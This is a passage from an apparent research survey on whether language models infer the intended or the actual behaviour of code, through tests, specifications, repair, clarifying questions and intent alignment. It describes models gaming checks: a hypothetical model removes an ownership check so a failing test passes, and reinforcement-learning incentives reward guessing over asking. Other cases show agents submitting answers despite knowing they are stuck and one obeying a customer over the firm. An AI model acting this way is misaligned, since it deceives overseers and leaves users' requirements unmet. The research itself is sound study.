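A model that judged perfectly by intended behaviour would score 100% in both columns. One that judged perfectly by actual behaviour would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, because the assertion fails on the faulty code.

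Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture actual behaviour. The fault lowered acceptance by 7 to 16 points, but this effect was small compared with the models' other errors. Three of the four models rejected about 40% or more of the correct assertions even with the original code, where actual and intended behaviour were the same. The prompt was also ambiguous, because it asked whether the assertion was "correct", which could reasonably be taken to mean that the test would pass.

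Names affected accuracy about as much as the faults did. Replacing the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0` reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the information in code about its purpose is in the names.

These models are now old, but tests that protect bugs are still a problem. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) injected small faults into 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty code.

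Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests locked the fault in, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optional setting, so a function failed when called in the default way. The model wrote a test that required the default call to fail. Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the faults through later changes to each library. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests that had locked in a fault still did so.

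These figures are better evidence about the tool than about the model. The model had up to six attempts to write a test that passed on the faulty code, so a model that worked out the intended behaviour immediately would have received an error message and another attempt. The tests that revealed faults were those that still failed after the last attempt, and an ordinary tool would have deleted them. In a 2024 paper on test generators such as CoverUp, Noble Saji Mathews and Meiyappan Nagappan criticised this design because it rejects the tests that expose bugs.

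Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a follow-up to the 2024 study in which models wrote tests for single functions. The tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the models wrote them from faulty code. Copying the bug is only part of the problem, since the tests missed three quarters of the faults even at the higher rate.

### The opposite mistake

Models also describe what code was meant to do when someone asks what it does. In an example from *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), a method returned the smallest element of a heap, a data structure designed to make that element quick to find. The researchers changed the method to return the last element instead, but GPT-4 summarised both versions as returning the smallest.

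The difficulty can also appear when models write tests. Charoosaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on 22,374 program variants. After a program's behaviour had changed, many of the tests that models wrote still matched the original program.

These mistakes are hard to reconcile with a general inability to infer intent. GPT-4 grasped the purpose of the heap method so readily that it overlooked what the code now did. The token-deletion check that always passed may have fooled a model in the same way. Whether a model misjudges purpose or behaviour probably depends on the evidence it has. Familiar names and structure suggest the purpose of the code, while an error message from a test run reveals its behaviour.

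### Checks written from documentation

A researcher can stop a bug from influencing a model by hiding the faulty code. In *SpecProbe*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2026) gave models a Java method's documentation, name and inputs, and an outline of the surrounding code, but not the method's body. Each model wrote a check on what should be true after the method ran. A program then inserted the check into the real code and ran the project's tests.

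In one example, the documentation says a method will "consume a quoted string", which implies the reading position must move forward. The faulty version returned the right text but sometimes left the position where it was. The model's check compared the position before and after the call and caught the bug.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 726 old bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection, and allowed it ten checks for each method the developers changed in the fix. It revealed 233 of these bugs (32%), but only 4 of 29 newer ones (14%). The newer sample is small, but the drop may mean that GPT-5.5 had memorized some of the older bugs.

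A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task revealed 80 of the 726 bugs. It caught none of the 39 that involved reading or writing streams of data, where the violated rules were mostly undocumented. For example, one encoder added a line break when its input was empty. The developers expected empty output in that case, but nothing in the documentation required it. The missing-information view predicts this pattern, in which success depends on whether somebody wrote the rule down.

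The small model also wrote checks for rules that nobody had intended. The researchers had it write one check for each of 500 randomly chosen methods that the bug fixes hadn't touched. Ninety-four checks raised an alarm. Of these alarms, 84 were spurious, seven came from ambiguous documentation, and three came from clear conflicts between documentation and code.

Many of the model's bad checks were too strict, typically requiring an exact result where the documentation specified something looser. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives a simple example. A sorting function has to put records in order, but a test that expects records with equal keys in a particular order may impose a requirement that nobody stated.

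### Specifications that are too weak

Specifications can also demand too little. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can finally judge a specification, but has also worked on a partial test that needs no user. The test applies to *postconditions*, which state what must be true when a function returns. Under this test, a postcondition is correct if it accepts the outputs of valid runs, and complete if it rejects deliberately altered outputs.

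For the delivery function, "the fee is 0 or 5" is correct but incomplete. It accepts every right answer, but also a $5 fee on a $50 order. "The fee is 0 if the total is at least 50, and otherwise 5" passes both parts of the test.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which Lahiri co-wrote, applied this test to 14,936 specifications of small Java methods. Language models had written about 95% of them, and older tools had written the rest. A verifier had already proved that the code satisfied every specification, but 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the valid outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

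One method in the study swaps the case of each letter. A model wrote a specification for it that required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter. The verifier accepted this specification, but a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would also have satisfied it.

The code in the study was correct, so a specification that fully described what it did would have passed the test. Because the models had the code, they could have passed without inferring its intent. Where they failed, they either missed some of the code's behaviour or left it out, since the verifier accepted weak specifications as readily as strong ones.

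An experiment with feedback supports the second explanation. Misu and colleagues showed coding agents how well their specifications did on a separate set of examples. This feedback raised the share of methods for which Codex produced adequate specifications from 60% to 75% in one collection, and from 25% to 41% in a harder one. Claude Code improved less, and more of its specifications failed verification, since a stronger claim is harder to prove.

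### Repairing broken access control

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (October 2026) argues that repairing an access-control flaw requires more knowledge of intent than finding one. A reviewer can notice that the invoicing site restricts its search but not its invoice display, and can report the inconsistency without knowing the exact policy. Whoever repairs the display has to decide who may see an invoice, which might be only the customer or might include the customer's accountant and the support staff. A patch that refuses everybody would stop the attack but make the site useless.

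In the notation used earlier, a patch must make served(*u*, *r*) false for every request in the reported attack. It must also leave served(*u*, *r*) true wherever it was true before and permitted(*u*, *r*) is true. The researchers tested this with 46 real flaws from six web applications. For each flaw, one script attempted the attack and another used the same feature legitimately. (Their collection shares the name BAC-Bench with Duarte and colleagues' separate one.)

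| Help that the model received | Successful repairs, average of eight models | Successful repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reply, with the files that the official fix changed | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Also error messages if the patch had formatting faults | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| Also a free choice of files to read | 66.0% | 75.4% |

Opus 4.8 reached 79.0% when it worked inside Claude Code. In the single-reply condition, 37.5% of all patches failed for reasons such as a wrong line count, before anyone could test their effect on access. The messages that helped models fix these faults contained no information about the policy.

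The additional files may have contained clues to the policy, but they also helped models understand the code. In a patch for the wiki software XWiki, Kimi K2.7-Code tried to enforce the right rule, which was to stop people from reactivating a disabled account, but it checked a property called `disabled` that didn't exist. XWiki instead records whether an account is `active`, in a file that the model hadn't received.

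The benchmark doesn't fully test the researchers' argument, because every model received a public description of the flaw and the steps for exploiting it. Such a description reveals much of the intended policy by identifying who could do something they shouldn't. That may be why Opus 4.8 repaired most of these flaws but found less than a quarter of those in AnonVul. The comparison is rough because the applications differ, but a model that writes a suitable rule after reading a description of the violation must have some ability to reason about policy.

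Failing tests provide similar help with ordinary bugs. Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair*, have a model describe the intended behaviour in words before it changes any code. In one example, a function that prepares command-line options split `--foo=bar` into two parts without checking that `--foo` was a known option. The model first guessed that everything after an unknown option should count as ordinary text. A failing test showed that this mishandled a later option, `-a`, and the model corrected its description and then the code. The system repaired 174 bugs in one version of Defects4J, 28 more than the best earlier tool, though its other features may have contributed to that result.

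### Asking one model both questions

The scores for predicting behaviour aren't directly comparable with the scores for tests, specifications and repairs, because the programs, models and tasks differ. A paired design would avoid this problem by testing one model on both the actual and the intended behaviour of the same program.

The researcher would collect programs with known bugs and choose an input for which the actual and intended results differ. In separate sessions, the model would answer "What does `delivery_fee(50)` return?" and "What should `delivery_fee(50)` return?" Suppose the results for 100 programs were as follows (the numbers are invented):

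| | Right about intended behaviour | Wrong about intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Right about actual behaviour | 60 | 25 |
| Wrong about actual behaviour | 5 | 10 |

The model was right about actual behaviour in 85 of the 100 programs and about intended behaviour in 65. The 70 programs where it got both right or both wrong don't show which question is harder. In the other 30, it was right only about actual behaviour 25 times and only about intended behaviour 5 times. If the questions were equally hard, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments.

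The wrong answers would also show how the model made its mistake. An answer that the fee on a $50 order should be $5 would come from copying the bug, and an answer that the function returns 0 would come from reading the comment instead of the code.

Such a result would not show that the model is bad at inference, because the intended behaviour might be impossible to infer from the material. Outside programmers should answer the same questions, as in the fair test described earlier. The researcher could also remove names and comments step by step to see when people and models start to fail. The set should include access rules as well as delivery fees, to test whether the weakness is general. If one weakness causes both kinds of error, models that do badly on one should tend to do badly on the other.

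Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment partly follows this design by pairing the same assertion with correct and faulty code, but it includes only one question, which is ambiguous. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) comes closer. Three models tried to repair faulty programs and predicted which lines a failing test would execute. On average, each model's predictions were more accurate for the bugs where its patch passed the tests. Understanding behaviour and restoring intended behaviour therefore seem to go together, though this may only be because simple bugs make both tasks easier.

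Training results also suggest that a model can get better at predicting what code does without getting better at inferring what it is supposed to do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which Meta added records of running Python programs to a small model's training. The model's score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 18.6% for a version trained without those records. But fixing real software takes many skills besides inferring intent, so the lack of improvement doesn't show which of them limited the model's score.

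*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error when models write new programs, where there is no existing code to copy. In one contest problem, a player may erase a number from a list if it isn't divisible by its position plus one, and has to erase the whole list. The description doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers move up after each deletion. For the list 1, 3, the player can erase the 1, because it isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too. If it keeps position 2, it has to stay, because it is divisible by 3. A program can implement either reading perfectly and still fail because the problem setter intended the other.

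One system predicts how a correct program should behave, compares this with what several candidate programs do, and decides whether each mismatch comes from an unclear description or a faulty program. It rewrites only the descriptions it judges unclear. This raised the share of problems solved by 9% to 24% relative to the best competing method, so misread requirements had been causing some of the failures. Once the system had clarified the descriptions, most of the remaining failures, as classified by a language model, were wrong algorithms, crashes and programs that ran too slowly. The tests used contest problems, which usually state their rules much more fully than a firm does when it orders an invoicing site.

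## Do models notice that a requirement is missing, and ask?

A programmer given the contest problem about erasing numbers could have asked whether the remaining numbers move up. When nobody has recorded what a program should do, asking is often the only reliable way to find out. Handling a missing requirement well takes three skills, and a model can have one without the others.

Suppose a firm asks for a page that displays an invoice but doesn't say who may open it. A model can fill the gap correctly by letting only the invoice's owner open the page, which is what most firms want, without noticing that the request left the matter open. If it does notice, it can ask a question that settles the matter, such as "May people at the same company open each other's invoices?" Asking "Do you have any other requirements?" probably wouldn't settle it, because the firm hadn't thought of the rule.

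### When a question is worth asking

On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, a reviewer who sees an invoice display with no ownership check should think there is a 31% chance that it is a bug. The reviewer can leave the code alone, add the check or ask the firm. Suppose that exposing private invoices would cost the firm $10,000, that locking coworkers out of shared ones would cost $2,000 in lost work, and that a question takes up $50 of somebody's time. The expected losses are

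- leave the code: 0.31 × $10,000 = $3,100
- add the check: 0.69 × $2,000 = $1,380
- ask: $50.

Asking is by far the best option. A reviewer who can't ask anyone should add the check, even though the code is probably fine without it, because a leak would be five times as bad as a lockout.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general rule to language models. The value of a question is the expected loss from the best action now, minus the expected loss from the best action after hearing the answer. Here that is $1,380 − $0, so the question is worth asking at any price below $1,380. This assumes the firm answers correctly. If it answered wrongly 10% of the time, the expected loss from asking would rise to $50 + 0.1 × ($3,100 + $1,380) = $498, which is still the lowest of the three.

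More evidence can make the question unnecessary:

| What the reviewer has seen | Chance of a bug | Leave the code | Add the check | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership check | 31% | $3,100 | $1,380 | $50 |
| Also a restricted search | 64% | $6,400 | $720 | $50 |
| Also a comment stating the rule | 99% | $9,900 | $20 | $50 |

A reviewer who has seen the comment should add the check without asking, so reading the rest of the code first can make a question unnecessary. Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. If a leak cost $100 and a lockout $20, adding the check would have an expected loss of $13.80 even with only a 31% chance that it was needed, and a $50 question would not be worth asking.

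A model could simply ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, but that policy ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared it with their own rule, which considers the stakes, and with other approaches. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, but not on coding tasks. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

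The calculation can't help a model that considers only one possible intention. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model itself estimates how likely each intention is. If it never considers that invoices might be private, it in effect gives that possibility a probability of zero, so asking about it appears to have no value.

### Missing requirements in SWE-bench

Real requests often have gaps. SWE-bench, long one of the best-known tests of coding agents, takes its tasks from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it never sees. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three per task. They flagged 38.3% as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. Those shares are probably somewhat too high,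 because one developer's objection was enough to flag a task.

In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting, and asked whether they were missing something. To pass, an agent had to make the function issue a warning with specific wording, including two version numbers. The developers had settled on that exact wording in a later discussion that the agent couldn't see.

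OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had drawn no serious objections, and AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

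Models had also seen some of the answers in training. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling that version 4.1 of the web framework Django had introduced a setting with that name. It neither inferred what the developers wanted nor asked them.

### Gaps that models fill by convention

Knowledge of ordinary practice is a more legitimate way to fill a gap. According to *TestJack* (2026), an analysis of coding benchmarks, task writers rely on it.

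*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other 10. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Access rules are often conditional too. For example, an employee may open an invoice only if they belong to the accounts department.

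Correct guesses were also less dependable than stated requirements. When a model's developer updated it, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. But stating more requirements in a prompt lowered accuracy on them by up to 19%. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3, and newer ones can presumably follow longer lists.

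Many of the requirements missing from programming requests are specific to the project. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real requests with an average of 4.5 unstated requirements each. In one, a user of the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine complained that importing tab-separated files removed spaces it should have kept. The request didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files, which shares much of the code, had to stay unchanged.

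Eighteen combinations of agent software and model completed 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model classified each failure by the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled cases. For most combinations, the most common cause was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all attempts. The agents had nobody to ask, and some of the unstated requirements may have been impossible to infer, because Zhou and colleagues derived them partly from the developers' finished code and discussions. The study therefore shows that filling gaps is hard, but it doesn't measure how many of the failures came from weak inference.

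### Noticing the gap

As early as 2023, *ClarifyGPT* had models ask about unclear programming requests. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) edited 164 programming problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. Later studies use agents and whole projects, so the models have more to read and can overlook more.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, which removed most of the detail. They gave agents either the full or the shortened report and recorded whether the agent asked a question in its first three turns. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, they told it that asking was critical to success.

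| Model | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, so it barely helped the model tell complete reports from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

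Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under either prompt, though it was able to ask useful ones. When the researchers required it to ask, it asked about six questions per task and obtained slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4 did with four.

These models are now old, and models may have memorized the original reports. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer models on 300 tasks, half of them changes to software and half database queries. Each task had three to five planted gaps that an agent couldn't close by guessing or searching. One query, for example, had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing said how quick a stop had to be. Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague at any time. These are the results for two of the four models, with three attempts at each task:

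| Model and task | Completed with all details given | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The completion rates make models look weaker than they are, because an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others, would notice all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that models could often complete without asking, which removed the gaps that models could fill by following convention. Even so, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks.

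Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks without looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many important ones.

Models that noticed a problem didn't always ask about it either. Trinh and colleagues classed some failures as problems with how the agent kept to its task. In 45% of Opus 4.6's failures of this kind, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

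More reasoning doesn't seem to make models much more likely to ask about missing details. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems, which left an average of 1.65 questions to ask per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. GPT-5 asked 0.70.

Models may not have needed to ask some of those questions. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, the annotators deleted a sample showing that the input ABC should produce ABCBA, and the model produced ABCCBA without asking. But the remaining text still specified the shortest palindrome that begins with the input, so the model had enough information and got the answer wrong.

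### Choosing the question

Once somebody tells a model to ask, its questions are often good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and instructions to clarify it. It questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, then built the software without further help. The researchers ran two of their nine models under three conditions:

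| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. Scores without questions were very low partly because the tests required details that no agent could guess and a client might not care about, such as the exact command for starting the program. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the jobs when allowed to ask questions.

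A model can get an answer and still misunderstand it. When Li and colleagues separately quizzed the models about the requirements, each model gave wrong answers for between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which also has agents build projects from vague requests, GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall.

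A question is also useless if the person can't answer it. A user who reports a bug can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not which internal error-handling step failed. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to prefer questions that users could answer and that affected whether the task succeeded. A coding agent fixed about 37% of shortened SWE-bench problems with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, though the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that extra questions often didn't improve results or made them worse, because they gave the agent irrelevant material to read.

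One way to ask fewer questions is to list possible questions first and then choose which to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) generates a wide range of questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it was better at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid unnecessary ones than methods that let the model decide what to ask, which often miss necessary questions.

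### Rewards for guessing

Models may learn to guess during training. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and hidden tests are a convenient source of those rewards. Suppose a task has two plausible readings, the tests accept only one, and nobody is available to answer questions. Choosing a reading with a 31% chance of being accepted earns an average of 0.31 points, while stopping to ask earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance would score better on average than a question.

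A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a failed test cost one point, a guess with probability *q* of being right would earn

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

on average. At 31% that is −0.38, so the model would do better to stop. Guessing would pay only above 50%.

Benchmarks give much the same incentive. According to Trinh and colleagues, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the 26 public coding benchmarks that six AI companies reported with their main models between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the designers fixed the required behaviour in advance and scored the agent on whether it achieved that behaviour. A useful question would seldom have earned credit, though this doesn't mean that the tasks had missing requirements.

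The most direct evidence comes from mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that rewarding models for definite answers during training made them less willing to decline questions that had no answer, and that adding unanswerable problems to the training reduced the effect. This suggests that training may also discourage coding agents from asking about missing requirements, but declining a maths problem isn't the same as asking a client a question, and an agent may stay silent for other reasons. *TestJack* notes that agents' instructions often tell them to make minimal changes, and that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement but skip it because meeting it wouldn't improve its test score. A missing feature therefore doesn't prove that the model overlooked the requirement.

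Training can also make models ask more. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a model trained on examples of unclear requests. It asked questions about 63.6% of the problems designed to need them, and 51.9% of its questions were good, compared with 23.0% of DeepSeek Chat's.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about a gap deliberately left in the task and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about database queries, so it had evidently learned something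 more general than where gaps tend to be in one kind of task. But the reward depends on a list of gaps that people wrote beforehand, so the model would lose 0.1 points for a sensible question about something they had overlooked.

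## What this implies for intent alignment

An assistant can misread its instructions and still be intent-aligned. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano counts an assistant as aligned if it buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, even if the operator prefers oranges. Teaching the assistant more about the operator's tastes would improve its help without making it more aligned.

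By this standard, most of the failures in the security tests are failures of competence. An agent that never works out that Graylog's Readers are allowed to create tokens only for themselves may still be trying as hard as it can to find the flaw. Christiano accepts that a broader definition, which required the system to get people's wishes right, would be defensible. He prefers the narrow definition because the broad one includes problems that he thinks are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), his stereotypical case of misalignment was a system that wants the world to contain lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

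The boundary between a mistake and misalignment is blurry when an assistant has to decide whether to ask a question. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. The $50 question about invoices involves roughly the same calculation. An assistant that guesses when it should have asked has made a mistake if it misjudged whether it could interrupt, but it is misaligned if it doesn't care about the answer. Christiano also admits that the definition is very imprecise, because the meaning of "trying" is unclear for an AI system, and the meaning of "what the operator wants" is even less clear.

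### Three histories of one missing check

Suppose a firm wants private invoices and asks a model to build the page that displays them. The finished page has no ownership check. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

| What happened | Would stating the rule more clearly help? |
|---|---|
| The model never considered that invoices might be private. | Yes |
| The model noted that invoices should be private, but the check made a test fail, so it removed the check. | Probably not, because it already knew the rule |
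| A customer's message asked for open access, and the model obeyed the customer instead of the firm. | Only if the firm also states whose instructions count |

In the top row, the model may well be aligned with the firm. In the middle row, it isn't. In the bottom row, it may be sincerely serving somebody, but that person isn't its principal. (If it honestly mistook the customer for the firm's manager, that would be another error of knowledge.)

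The code is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. In a separate session, an investigator could ask the model who should be able to read invoices, or could state the rule plainly and run the task again. If the model then adds the check, it probably didn't have the rule in mind before.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an AI system can't learn what people want just by watching what they do. It needs further assumptions, even if it can already predict everything they will do.

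In their notation, a person's policy π gives the action they take in each situation. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to what the person wants. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if

*p*(*R*) = π.

Take the developer of the invoicing site, who restricted the search but left the invoice display open. All of these pairs explain that behaviour:

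| What the developer wants (*R*) | How the developer acts on it (*p*) |
|---|---|
| Private invoices everywhere | Adds checks, but forgets one on the display |
| A restricted search and an open display | Always does what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Writes this code whatever they want |
| An open search and a restricted display | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Shared invoices everywhere | Does what the forgetful developer would do with the opposite goal |

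Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy, like a developer who writes the same code whatever they want it to do. Watching a person therefore can't rule out any goal. The potential harm is also large, because whatever an AI system does in response, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

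Most of the explanations in the table are silly, and it is natural to respond that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't help. They measure the complexity *K* of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has an explanation can get the policy from it by applying *p* to *R*. That takes only a short extra instruction, so *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* for some small *c*.
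2. Anyone who has the policy can build the explanation that the developer wanted exactly this code. They give a reward of 1 to whatever the developer does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. These instructions are short as well, so this explanation has a complexity of at most *K*(π) + *c*.
3. The complexity of "they wanted exactly this" is therefore at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + 2*c*, whichever explanation (*p*, *R*) one compares it with. The true explanation can be only slightly simpler, if it is simpler at all.
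4. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the table's last row, also takes only a short instruction. So simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The true explanation is probably much more complex than "they wanted exactly this", because it has to describe every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and present it as a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation was a single character.

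If we assume that developers wanted exactly what their code does, no program ever has a bug. Reviewers avoid this conclusion by making other assumptions about developers. In the earlier estimate of whether a missing check was a mistake, the 90% chance that invoices were private was an assumption about goals, and the 5% chance of forgetting a check was an assumption about the planner. The reviewer couldn't have done the calculation without some figure for forgetting. Engler and colleagues' principle that programmers are usually right is another assumption about the planner.

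Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. Language models have presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from text in which people state their wishes and admit their mistakes. This makes the theorem less worrying in practice, at least for wishes that most people share. The theorem still holds, because writing is also behaviour, and taking a statement as sincere is one more assumption.

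### Giving an assistant a reason to ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to build uncertainty about goals into an AI system. Researchers now call such models *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines them as games in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. Only the human knows what earns the reward, so the assistant has to learn it from what the human says and does.

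Suppose the assistant has prepared a change to the invoicing site. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm wants the change, which would then be worth 1 unit, and a 20% chance that the change would cost the firm 2 units. The expected values are

- make the change now: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4
- let the firm approve or reject it: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The assistant does better by letting the firm decide, even though the change is probably fine. If it were certain that the firm wanted the change, it would expect 1 unit either way and have no reason to wait. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to accept correction as well as to ask questions. (The example assumes that the firm judges correctly and that its time costs nothing.)

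Assistance games still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. To learn from the human's actions, the assistant needs a model of how people act on their goals, which is an assumption about the planner. The goals it considers must also include the right one. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier studies described the goal with around ten or fewer variables and used unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's own environment has about 10^400 possible goals.

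Even with a good model of the human, finding the best joint strategy can take too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions between a human and an assistant. Its efficient algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the reward that the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think are hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on ordinary tasks.

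The biggest limitation is that such a game assumes the assistant and the human share a reward, so the assistant only has to learn what that reward is. The model that removes the ownership check to pass a test has a different problem, which more information about the firm's wishes wouldn't solve.

### Was understanding ever the hard part?

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a dispute about which of these problems AI safety researchers had originally expected to be hard. The post addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

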